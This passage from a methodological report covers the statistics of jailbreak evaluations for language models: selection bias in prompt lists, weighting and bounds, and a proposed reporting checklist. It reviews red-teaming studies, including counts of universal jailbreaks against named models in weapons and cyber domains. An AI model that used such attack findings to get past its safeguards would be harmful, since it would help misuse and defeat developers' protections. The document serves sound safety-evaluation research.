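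How far this is true depends on what attackers can choose. Someone who wants a specific piece of malware can choose the wording and the attack, but gains nothing if the model will write fake reviews. For that person, the relevant figure is a rate over repeated attempts at one goal, such as the ASR at N, which a developer can still average over the goals that people have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the complement of this figure, the rate at which the model resists all n attempts. A maximum over goals matters when an attacker would accept any of them, for instance someone who wants to embarrass a company with any forbidden output.

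A maximum is hard to estimate because a larger sample can always turn up something worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate upper quantiles instead. For each query, they estimate p, the chance that the model produces the harmful output. Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n reaches. To forecast Q(n) for large n, they convert p to −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest values against log n, and extend it.

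A test of this forecasting method used machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a risk early but too rough for comparing two similar models.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and selection violates that assumption. Suppose one real request in 1,000 breaks a model more than half the time, and a filter that favours previously successful prompts raises the share of such requests in the test list to one in 100. A forecast based on the list would overestimate their frequency in real use tenfold. A filter that keeps only prompts the model refused would cause an underestimate, because it removes the requests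 most likely to succeed.

The same failure filter helps when the goal is to find a bad case. A random list of 100 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these very vulnerable requests, while the filtered list has a 37% chance. The table shows how each quantity changes when a list contains too many easy targets.

| Question | Suitable quantity | Effect of too many easy targets |
|---|---|---|
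| How often does misuse succeed overall? | Average rate | Too high |
| How much harm does it do? | Severity-weighted rate | Too high if the severe requests are also too easy |
| How vulnerable is the worst request in 1,000? | Upper quantile | Too high |
| Can the model fail badly at all? | Maximum | Easier to find, and never overstated |

Apart from judge errors, the highest success probability on any list is a valid lower bound for the population, however someone chose the list.

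A severity-weighted success rate is still an average, so weighting can correct it for selection if the sample includes enough severe prompts. If 10 of 200 prompts carry half the total weight and every prompt has a 50% success rate, the standard error is 8.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the plain average. The weighted rate is then about as precise as a plain average over 38 prompts.

A developer can report separate results for different sets of prompts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI gave results on challenging prompts and also estimated rates on a sample resembling ordinary traffic.

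### Drawing prompts at random from a list

To draw a random sample, researchers need a sampling frame, a list of everything that could be drawn. In a probability sample, every unit on the list has a known chance of selection above zero, though the chances needn't be equal. Kawano and colleagues treat the whole evaluation set as a finite population with a fixed true average, so if samples were drawn repeatedly from the list, 95% of the resulting 95% intervals should contain that average.

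Maple and colleagues had a suitable sampling frame, a public set of about 12,000 prompts, but didn't sample from it at random. They ran the prompts on 12 models, kept those that got an unsafe response from at least two, and ranked these by how many models responded safely. The top 75 in each category went to reviewers as candidates.

This procedure finds prompts that most models handle safely until someone attacks them, but it also largely fixes the baseline in advance. If a category had 75 prompts with exactly two unsafe responses, every candidate had a baseline of 2 in 12, or 17%, on the screening models, whether the category's overall rate was 1% or 50%. Without an attack, the eight models in the final test gave unsafe responses to 11% of the chosen prompts, but this isn't an estimate of the rate on all 12,000.

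Researchers could keep the benefit of screening without this drawback. They would group the prompts in the pool by number of unsafe responses, randomly draw many prompts from the most useful groups and a few from every other group, and record each group's sampling rate.

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list of prompts it was drawn from, called the sampling frame. A random sample of AdvBench represents the prompts that one language model wrote in 2023, so it does not correct for how those prompts differ from real misuse.

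### What happens without a random draw

Kawano and colleagues showed how biased selection distorts estimates, using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They divided the responses into 63 groups, by language model and type of conversation, and tried to estimate each group's mean rating from a sample. Because the dataset contains every rating, they could compare the estimates with the true means.

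Participants had compared responses and chosen the one they preferred. The chosen responses had a mean rating of 81.7 and the others 54.1. For this demonstration, the researchers made the selection slightly unfair by sampling chosen responses at about half the rate of the others, then analysed the results as if the draw had been fair. They repeated this 100 times at each sample size. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true mean much less than 95% of the time.

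The selection was weaker than it sounds. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its being sampled was only about 0.03. The selection formula from the start of the report converts this into a bias:

bias = 0.029 × √(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 0.126 standard deviations of the ratings.

The next table shows what a constant bias of this size does to a nominal 95% interval, using the usual normal approximation.

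| Ratings in the sample | Bias ÷ standard error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 200 | 1.8 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2% |

A jailbreak study with thousands of prompts chosen for convenience could be more misleading than one with fifty, because its error bars look smaller.

Once a sample is random, cheap predictions can make it more precise. Suppose an automated judge scores every response in the pool and people label a random sample. With equal sampling chances, the estimate is

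mean judge score over the pool + mean of (human label − judge score) over the sample.

The second term removes the judge's average error. Kawano and colleagues sampled 10% of the questions in a benchmark and estimated one model's accuracy on each of 34 question types. The typical error was 8.2 points with plain sampling and 7.4 when they used earlier models' success on each question as the prediction. It fell to 5.9 when they also used information from related question types. A poor predictor raised the error to 10.6 points unless they scaled down its influence. This approach could help jailbreak studies that report rates for categories with only ten prompts. But it can't correct a biased sample, because the judge's errors on the selected responses may differ from its errors on the rest.

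### Weighting a filtered list

If someone has already filtered the list, weighting may undo the damage. Inverse probability weighting counts each tested prompt as 1 ÷ π prompts, where π is its inclusion probability. A prompt with a 25% chance of selection stands for itself and three similar ones that dropped out. With N prompts in the pool and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

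pool rate ≈ (1/N) Σ (y_i ÷ π_i),

summed over the tested prompts. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a prompt enters the sum with probability π_i and counts 1 ÷ π_i times when it does.

In a hypothetical pool of 500 overt and 500 subtle prompts, a filter keeps 90% of the overt prompts and 30% of the subtle ones. An attack succeeds on 20% of the overt prompts and 60% of the subtle ones.

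| | Overt | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the pool | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Prompts kept | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Successes among those kept | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Weight of each prompt | 1.11 | 3.33 | |
| Weighted successes | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The filtered list gives a success rate of 180 ÷ 600 = 0.30, while the weighted estimate is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.40, the true rate for the pool. When the weights depend only on prompt type, this is the same arithmetic as direct standardisation. The correction can change how attacks rank. A second attack that succeeds on 35% of both types would beat the first on the filtered list, 0.35 to 0.30, but lose on the full pool, 0.35 to 0.40.

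Weighting reduces precision because a few prompts may have a large influence on the estimate. The effective sample size is roughly (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is each prompt's weight. Here, 600 prompts give an effective sample size of 450.

The loss can be much worse for rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it, but leave this to future work. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of 1 million conversations, and reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the rest. They find 50 harmful responses in the first group and one in the second. The estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,490, and about two thirds of it comes from the single harmful response in the second group.

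Weighting recovers the pool's rate, apart from sampling error, under three conditions:

1. Researchers know the inclusion probabilities or can estimate them.
2. No prompt in the pool has an inclusion probability of zero.
3. Nothing missing from the weights affects both a prompt's selection and its chance of success.

A properly recorded random draw meets all three conditions by design. A filter often fails the second condition because it applies a fixed rule. Weighting cannot recover the 63 AdvBench prompts that the moderation filter removed from the OTTER study. Treating a filter as a random draw with a 90% or 30% chance makes sense only if the dropped prompts of each type resemble the kept ones, as the third condition requires.

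Suppose the filter dropped the most vulnerable subtle prompts, so the attack would succeed on 80% of the 350 lost prompts rather than 60%. The true pool rate is then 0.47, but the weighted estimate is still 0.40. A refusal filter is likely to cause this problem. The model's willingness to help with a request affects both whether the prompt passes the filter and whether an attack succeeds, and a label like "subtle" captures only part of that willingness.

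### When part of the pool was never tested

If half the pool is untested and the attack succeeds on 20% of the rest, the tested half contributes 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 to the pool rate. The untested half contributes between 0 and 0.50. The pool rate therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.60, before allowing for sampling error. In general, if the tested share is t and its success rate is r,

t × r ≤ pool rate ≤ t × r + (1 − t).

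Economists and statisticians call these Manski bounds. They need no assumption about why prompts are missing, and their width always equals the untested share, so they are nearly useless for a small selected subset. The MLCommons prompts are about 2% of their source, so an attack rate of 19% on them means the rate for the full set could be anywhere from under 1% to 98%.

Bounds on the difference between two attacks' success rates are even wider. If attack A leads attack B by 20 points on the tested half of the pool, its lead on the whole pool could be from −40 to +60 points.

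An extra assumption can narrow the range. If a refusal filter removed the untested half, those prompts are probably at least as easy to attack as the tested ones, and assuming this raises the lower limit from 0.10 to 0.20. The assumption can fail because some jailbreaks degrade answers the model would otherwise have given.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive an upper bound for cases where researchers know only some of the causes of selection in the target population. It weights for the known causes and assumes the worst about the others. In a simple jailbreak test with known harm categories and an unknown mix of wording, their formula reduces to

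pool rate ≤ Σ w_k × (highest success rate for any type of wording in category k),

where w_k is the category's share of the target population. With one category and the rates from the filter example, the bound is 0.60, the rate for subtle prompts. The true rate was 0.40.

This bound also requires researchers to identify and record every cause of selection in the test data, and to know the averages and variances of these variables in the target population. Every type of prompt in the population must appear in the test, so the method can't help with a stratum that nobody sampled. Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method on synthetic data and medical records.

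### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong an uncheckable assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In an early, famous example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the suggestion that a hidden trait made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. They argued that if smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. No known trait differed nearly that much between the two groups.

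For the filtered list, the uncertain number is d, the success rate on the 350 dropped subtle prompts. If the other rates stay fixed, the success rate for the whole pool is 0.19 + 0.35 × d.

| Success rate on dropped subtle prompts | Pool rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.33 |
| 60% (the assumption behind the weights) | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.47 |

The rival attack, with its steady 35% success rate, would overtake the first attack if d were below 46%. Readers can then judge whether the dropped prompts could be that much harder than the kept ones, which succeed 60% of the time.

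More formal versions limit how far the true selection probabilities may differ from the estimated ones and report the resulting range. Liu, Wang and Altman object that researchers often have to choose these limits without much basis, and that the ranges can be too wide to be useful.

### Applying a result to another population

Transportability is whether a result from one population holds in another. In *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2010), Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart reweighted the participants in a 1996 trial of HIV drugs to resemble people with HIV in the United States in 2006. The benefit remained but was about 12% weaker. This estimate is valid only if they measured and correctly modelled the traits that affected both who joined the trial and how well the drugs worked.

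Researchers could estimate the jailbreak success rate for real misuse by taking the success rate for each type of prompt from a public benchmark and weighting it by that type's share of the misuse in a company's logs. If the rates are 20% for overt prompts and 60% for subtle ones, and 70% of logged misuse is overt, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32. The company could publish the shares without releasing anyone's conversations. The estimate depends on overt benchmark prompts succeeding as often as overt real ones, and likewise for subtle prompts.

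Williams and colleagues measured how well WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, can stand in for private traffic without reweighting. Their predictions of later misbehaviour rates from WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 from recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 64% of the time. Weighting its conversations to match today's mix of topics might close part of the gap with private data.

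Applying a success rate measured on test prompts to real requests is harder than applying a medical trial's result to new patients, because attackers change their requests when a defence blocks them. The mix of requests in last month's logs may be out of date soon after a new defence appears.

### What researchers have tried on jailbreaks

Most of these corrections are standard in other fields but apparently untested on jailbreak success rates.

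| Method | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for each source of prompts | Jailbreak defences, by Hong and colleagues |
| Forecasts of upper quantiles | Harmful queries about dangerous substances, with no correction for selection |
| Uniform sampling of real traffic | Forbidden content and other misbehaviour in ChatGPT, but not the success rates of particular attacks |
| Random sampling with known probabilities | Benchmark questions and user ratings |
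| Inverse probability weighting to undo a prompt filter | A proposal for jailbreak data |
| Bounds under partly known selection | Medical prediction; a proposal for jailbreak data |
| Formal sensitivity analysis and transport | Epidemiology; a proposal for jailbreak data |

The closest practical use of weighting is in content moderation. Kawano and colleagues cite a system at Pinterest that uses a daily random sample and a Horvitz–Thompson-type estimator to estimate how common policy-violating content is.

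A team that already has results for every prompt on a list could run a first test of weighting on jailbreaks without new attacks. It would apply a refusal or moderation filter to the list, weight the surviving prompts by category and wording, and compare the weighted success rate with the known rate for the full list. If the two differed by more than sampling error, something not captured by the category and wording labels would be affecting both which prompts survive the filter and which succeed. The team would then know not to rely on those weights for lists whose dropped prompts are no longer available.

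## What a report of a jailbreak success rate should contain

The corrections in the last section need facts that only the original team has and that readers can rarely recover later, such as how many prompts a filter removed and which ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. They say outsiders usually can't correct such problems unless the original team logged its experiment in great detail. They ran new experiments themselves because reanalysing existing logs was not enough.

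### Ten items and the errors they expose

| Item | What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Which requests the rate should describe, and how much each kind counts | Treating the rate on one list as the rate for real misuse |
| Source of the candidates | Who or what wrote them, when, and which older sets they draw on | "Independent" confirmations that reuse AdvBench prompts |
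| Flow chart | How many prompts each step removed, and why | Selection bias from filters |
| Deduplication settings | Similarity measure, threshold, grouping rule, which copy stayed | An average that depends on one repeated request |
| Category counts | Prompts and success rate in each category | Rankings that reverse when the mix changes |
| Baseline compliance | Same prompts, same judge, at least as many tries as the attack gets | Crediting the attack with answers the model gives anyway |
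| Results before and after each filter | Baseline and ASR at every step | Gains that come from the filter |
| Intervals | A method that covers the choice of prompts and any clusters among them | False precision from near-copies or repeated runs |
| Item-level results | One row per prompt, including the removed ones | Gaps that nobody else can test, pair or reweight |
| Subset fixed before testing | The date, the rule and the random seed | Favourable subsets chosen after the results |

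The items above concern the prompts. A full report also needs the judge's error rates and the number of attempts, which Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, want researchers to specify in advance. They cite a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so reporting the intervals listed above is far from routine.

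AI researchers who write literature reviews already know the flow chart. Ulurmak and Kurban found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates and screened the remaining 2,207. They then assessed 389 studies in full and excluded 16 of those, recording the reasons, which left 373. A jailbreak paper could use a few lines to report how many prompts it started with, how many it removed at each stage and why.

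### What medical researchers have to report

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for decades. CONSORT, the standard for randomised trials, dates from 1996, and STARD, the standard for studies of diagnostic tests, dates from 2003. The current version of each has 30 items and a flow diagram.

The STARD items that matter most here concern how patients were selected for the study. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), asks for the eligibility criteria, how, where and when potential participants were identified, and whether they formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. Most jailbreak papers would have to report a convenience series of prompts. *STARD 2015* also requires a report of how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, which helps readers spot the spectrum bias described earlier.

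In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask trial authors to report how many participants entered each group, received the treatment and reached the final analysis, with reasons for every loss. Authors must separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of later. The statement also has a new item on where other researchers can get the anonymised data on individual participants, the medical equivalent of item-level results. Neither checklist has an item on near-duplicates, since patients are rarely near-identical.

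### Did the checklists improve reporting?

The CONSORT checklist probably made reports of trials more complete, but only modestly. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was significant at the 1% level on five of them. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may have been more careful to begin with. Three of the five reviewers had led CONSORT's development.

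*Radiology* endorsed the STARD reporting checklist from the start and made reporting checklists compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) scored 39 of the journal's diagnostic studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019 in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*. The median score rose only from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29 items, but some items changed far more than others.

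| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| Type of sample (consecutive, random or convenience) | 56% | 93% |
| Reason for the sample size | 5% | 11% |
| Full table of test results against true condition | 5% | 11% |
| Handling of missing results | 31% | 22% |

There was no comparison journal, so some of the change may reflect a general trend. But the two items that improved most, the flow diagram and the type of sample, are also the ones jailbreak papers most need, and an editor can check both at a glance. The items that hardly changed require more work or reveal more about the data.

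The best evidence comes from a small randomised trial at the journal *BMJ Open*, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020). The trial included 24 manuscripts, all submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist. For half of them, an expert checked the manuscript against eight core items and sent the authors specific requests. Each check took about 87 minutes. The manuscripts without the check reported an average of 5.68 of the eight items, despite their completed checklists. The revised manuscripts that had been checked reported 1.43 more (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58).

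A conference that only adds a jailbreak checklist to its submission page should expect little improvement in reporting. Even with the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials long established, the review *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* found a flow diagram in only 76.6% of articles, and full numbers with reasons for noninclusion in 55.0%. Complete reporting also doesn't make a study good, since a team can fully describe a badly biased prompt list, but it does let readers see the bias.

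### Existing proposals for jailbreak tests

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures, for instance with a threat model.
2. Make sure that the quantities behind two rates are comparable.
3. Check that complying with each base prompt would really count as a failure.
4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

These cover the target population and the validity of the prompts, but not the number of prompts each filter removed, the deduplication settings or a list fixed in advance.

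Beyer and colleagues propose a predefined development subset and want the documentation to state which claims each subset can support. Chouldechova and colleagues let researchers choose any target population they can define, while Beyer and colleagues want public sets limited to content that most or all developers consider harmful. That limit makes the sets fairer for ranking models from different companies, but less useful to a developer who wants to test its own policy.

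### The AI Security Leaderboard

A recent test of leading commercial models shows how much of the checklist a careful team already reports. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily common jailbreaks get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons or with cyberattacks. A model meets the paper's "Minimal Standard" if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets such help.

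The test uses two sets of prompts, DeepHarm and Propensity. Each set has 180 prompts, with 36 in each of five domains. DeepHarm contains technical requests that are harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. The requests in Propensity are less technical and have an obviously harmful aim.

For DeepHarm, a jailbroken language model wrote 15 candidate prompts on each of 30 subtopics, 450 in all. The same model refined them, three other models rated them, and the team picked six per subtopic. Two outside experts then rated each selected prompt, and the team revised those that fell short. These details are enough to draw most of the flow chart, but they don't include the reasons for dropping the other 270 candidates. For Propensity, the team replaced duplicates and unworkable prompts without saying how many there were or how similar two prompts had to be to count as duplicates.

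For a strict baseline, Timm and colleagues sent every unmodified prompt to each model ten times and counted the prompt as answered if any of the ten responses passed all three automated judges.

| Model | DeepHarm prompts answered (of 180) | Propensity prompts answered (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 0 |

The attacks apparently got one try per prompt, so the rule can only understate what they add. In JailbreakRadar the imbalance was reversed, with one plain try against about 50 attacked ones. All 17 answers were to DeepHarm prompts, whose wording doesn't reveal a harmful aim. That fits the evidence that models refuse overt wording more readily, although the two sets also contain different requests. Category counts matter too, because Grok 4.5 answered 4% of the 360 prompts overall but 7 of the 36 radiological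 and nuclear ones in DeepHarm.

The main result is the number of "universal" jailbreaks, those that succeed on at least 75% of the 72 prompts in a domain. An attack that just qualifies, with 54 successes, has a 95% interval of about 64% to 84%, so it could easily fall below 75% on a different set of 72 prompts. The published intervals around the counts reflect uncertainty from the sampling of attacks, but not from the choice of prompts.

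How the team chose its attacks made a very large difference. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 500 that an experienced tester put together, the numbers were 385 and 231. For Grok 4.5, the share rose from 6% to 77%. Because Timm and colleagues report the two groups separately, readers can see that the increase comes from the selection of attacks. The same practice would work for prompt filters. (Neither group contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.)

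They also follow the fourth recommendation above, at least for the models they used to check the judges. The judges missed 23.0% of real successes on Grok 4.3 and 24.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, random samples of 100 responses per model contained no real successes after a second review, so there was no miss rate to calculate. The samples suggest that successes against those two models were rare.

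### System cards and MLCommons

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card handles the target population well because it reports results on harder prompts separately from estimates for ordinary traffic.

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, reports that it narrowed about 12,000 prompts to 825 candidates and then to 264 final choices for its jailbreak benchmark, which is enough to outline a flow chart. The most useful addition would be the attacks' success rate on a random sample of the rejected prompts, which would narrow the very wide bounds in the last section. Beyer and colleagues welcome AILuminate's larger scale, but a report on a larger set should still explain the selection of prompts in as much detail as a report on a small one.

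### A specimen report

The following report describes an imaginary attack on an imaginary model, and **every number in it is invented**. The first table combines the flow chart with the results at each step.

| Step | Removed | Left | Baseline | ASR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect candidates | – | 1,000 | 23.5% | 43.0% | 19.5 points |
| Compare with the written policy | 200 (140 break no rule, 60 have no possible answer) | 800 | 14.4% | 36.3% | 21.9 points |
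| Merge near-duplicates | 300 | 500 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 26.0 points |
| Keep only prompts the model refuses | 100 | 400 | 0.0% | 35.0% | 35.0 points |

The second table gives the other items. The main result uses the 500 prompts left after merging, because the stated population includes requests that the model answers without an attack.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target population | Single English messages that break the developer's policy of 1 March; five categories count equally |
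| Source of the candidates | 600 from three named public sets, 400 that a named language model wrote in February |
| Deduplication settings | Named embedding model, threshold 0.90, all linked prompts in one group, one kept at random |
| Category counts, with baseline and ASR | Fraud 150 (30%, 60%); harassment 120 (25%, 50%); malware 100 (10%, 40%); drugs 80 (17.5%, 37.5%); weapons 50 (2%, 20%) |
| Main result | ASR 41.5%, baseline 16.9%, one attempt each |
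| 95% interval for the ASR | 35.5% to 47.5%, with clustered errors for 125 sentence templates of four prompts each |
| Item-level results | 1,000 rows: identifier, category, template, duplicate group, step at which the prompt dropped out, both outcomes |
| Fixed before testing | Prompt identifiers, filter rules and random seed posted on 10 March; first attack on 14 March |

The ASR ranges from 35% to 46% and the gain from 19.5 to 35 points, even though the attack and the model stay the same. A paper could report the largest gain by giving only the last row of the first table, or the highest ASR by stopping one row earlier. Equal category weights lower the ASR from 46.0% to 41.5% because fraud, the easiest category to attack, makes up 30% of the prompts but gets only 20% of the weight. The 35% ASR measures how often the attack overcomes a refusal.

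### When the checklist is unnecessary

To show that a model can fail, testers need only one clearly forbidden request and a response that clearly fulfils it. They don't need a representative sample or most of the checklist.

A study can also show that failures happen and compare how often they happen. Timm and colleagues argue that any universal jailbreak in such dangerous domains calls for better safeguards. That argument holds however they chose the prompts, but their ranking of models and their estimates of what a jailbreak costs to find depend on the prompts and attacks they chose.

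### The cost of fuller reporting

Most of the checklist requires only counts and settings that the team already has. Reporting results before and after each filter requires extra runs, and a university group may not be able to afford to run an expensive attack on every prompt the filters removed. The team can instead estimate these results by attacking a random sample of the removed prompts. Fifty from each filtering step would give a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large effect.

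Testing in stages also saves money. Timm and colleagues first ran 1,500 attacks on four models with only eight prompts per domain, which required 240,000 combinations of attack, model and prompt instead of the 2.16 million needed for all 360 prompts. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of the eight prompts were tested on 24 new prompts per domain, and those that succeeded on at least half of the 24 were tested on all 72 prompts per domain. If results on different prompts are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 80% has a 99% chance of passing the first stage, so the method drops few strong attacks.

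The final 72 prompts include the 32 from the first two stages, on which the surviving attacks had already done well. The success rate on the other 40 would better estimate how the attacks do on new prompts, and a team with item-level results could report it without further testing.

### Publishing prompts or keeping them secret

Developers can train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident, which makes their defences look stronger than they are. Detailed technical requests can also contain hazardous information. Timm and colleagues print one DeepHarm example with the key details blanked out.

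Keeping the prompts secret also means that readers can't check whether the requests are even harmful and have to trust whoever wrote them. Chouldechova and colleagues needed public access to the JailbreakRadar prompts to show that many of them broke no rule.

Most of the checklist avoids this conflict because counts, thresholds and category results reveal no prompts. A team can share the rest with selected people. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its report on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Developers need such details to fix weaknesses, but a later test with the same material will partly measure how well they patched against that material. The team therefore has reason to keep a separate set of prompts that no developer sees, and to replace it regularly, as Beyer and colleagues propose. It could also publish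 a random tenth of the secret prompts for anyone to check, then retire them from the test.

Hashed identifiers would let outsiders use item-level results without seeing the prompts. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. In practice, someone who has only the string can recover the text only by guessing it and checking. Two teams that publish hashes can therefore find the prompts they have in common and compare their attacks on those prompts. If a team posts its hashes before the experiment, an auditor with access to the prompts can later confirm that the list didn't change.

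However, short harmful requests are easy to guess, and anyone can hash all of AdvBench in a second. For secret prompts, the team should add a long random key to each text before hashing it and share the key only with auditors and trusted partners. The key prevents others from matching prompts across papers, so public prompts should keep plain hashes. Changing a single comma also produces a completely different hash, so the results file still has to state which prompts are near-duplicates.
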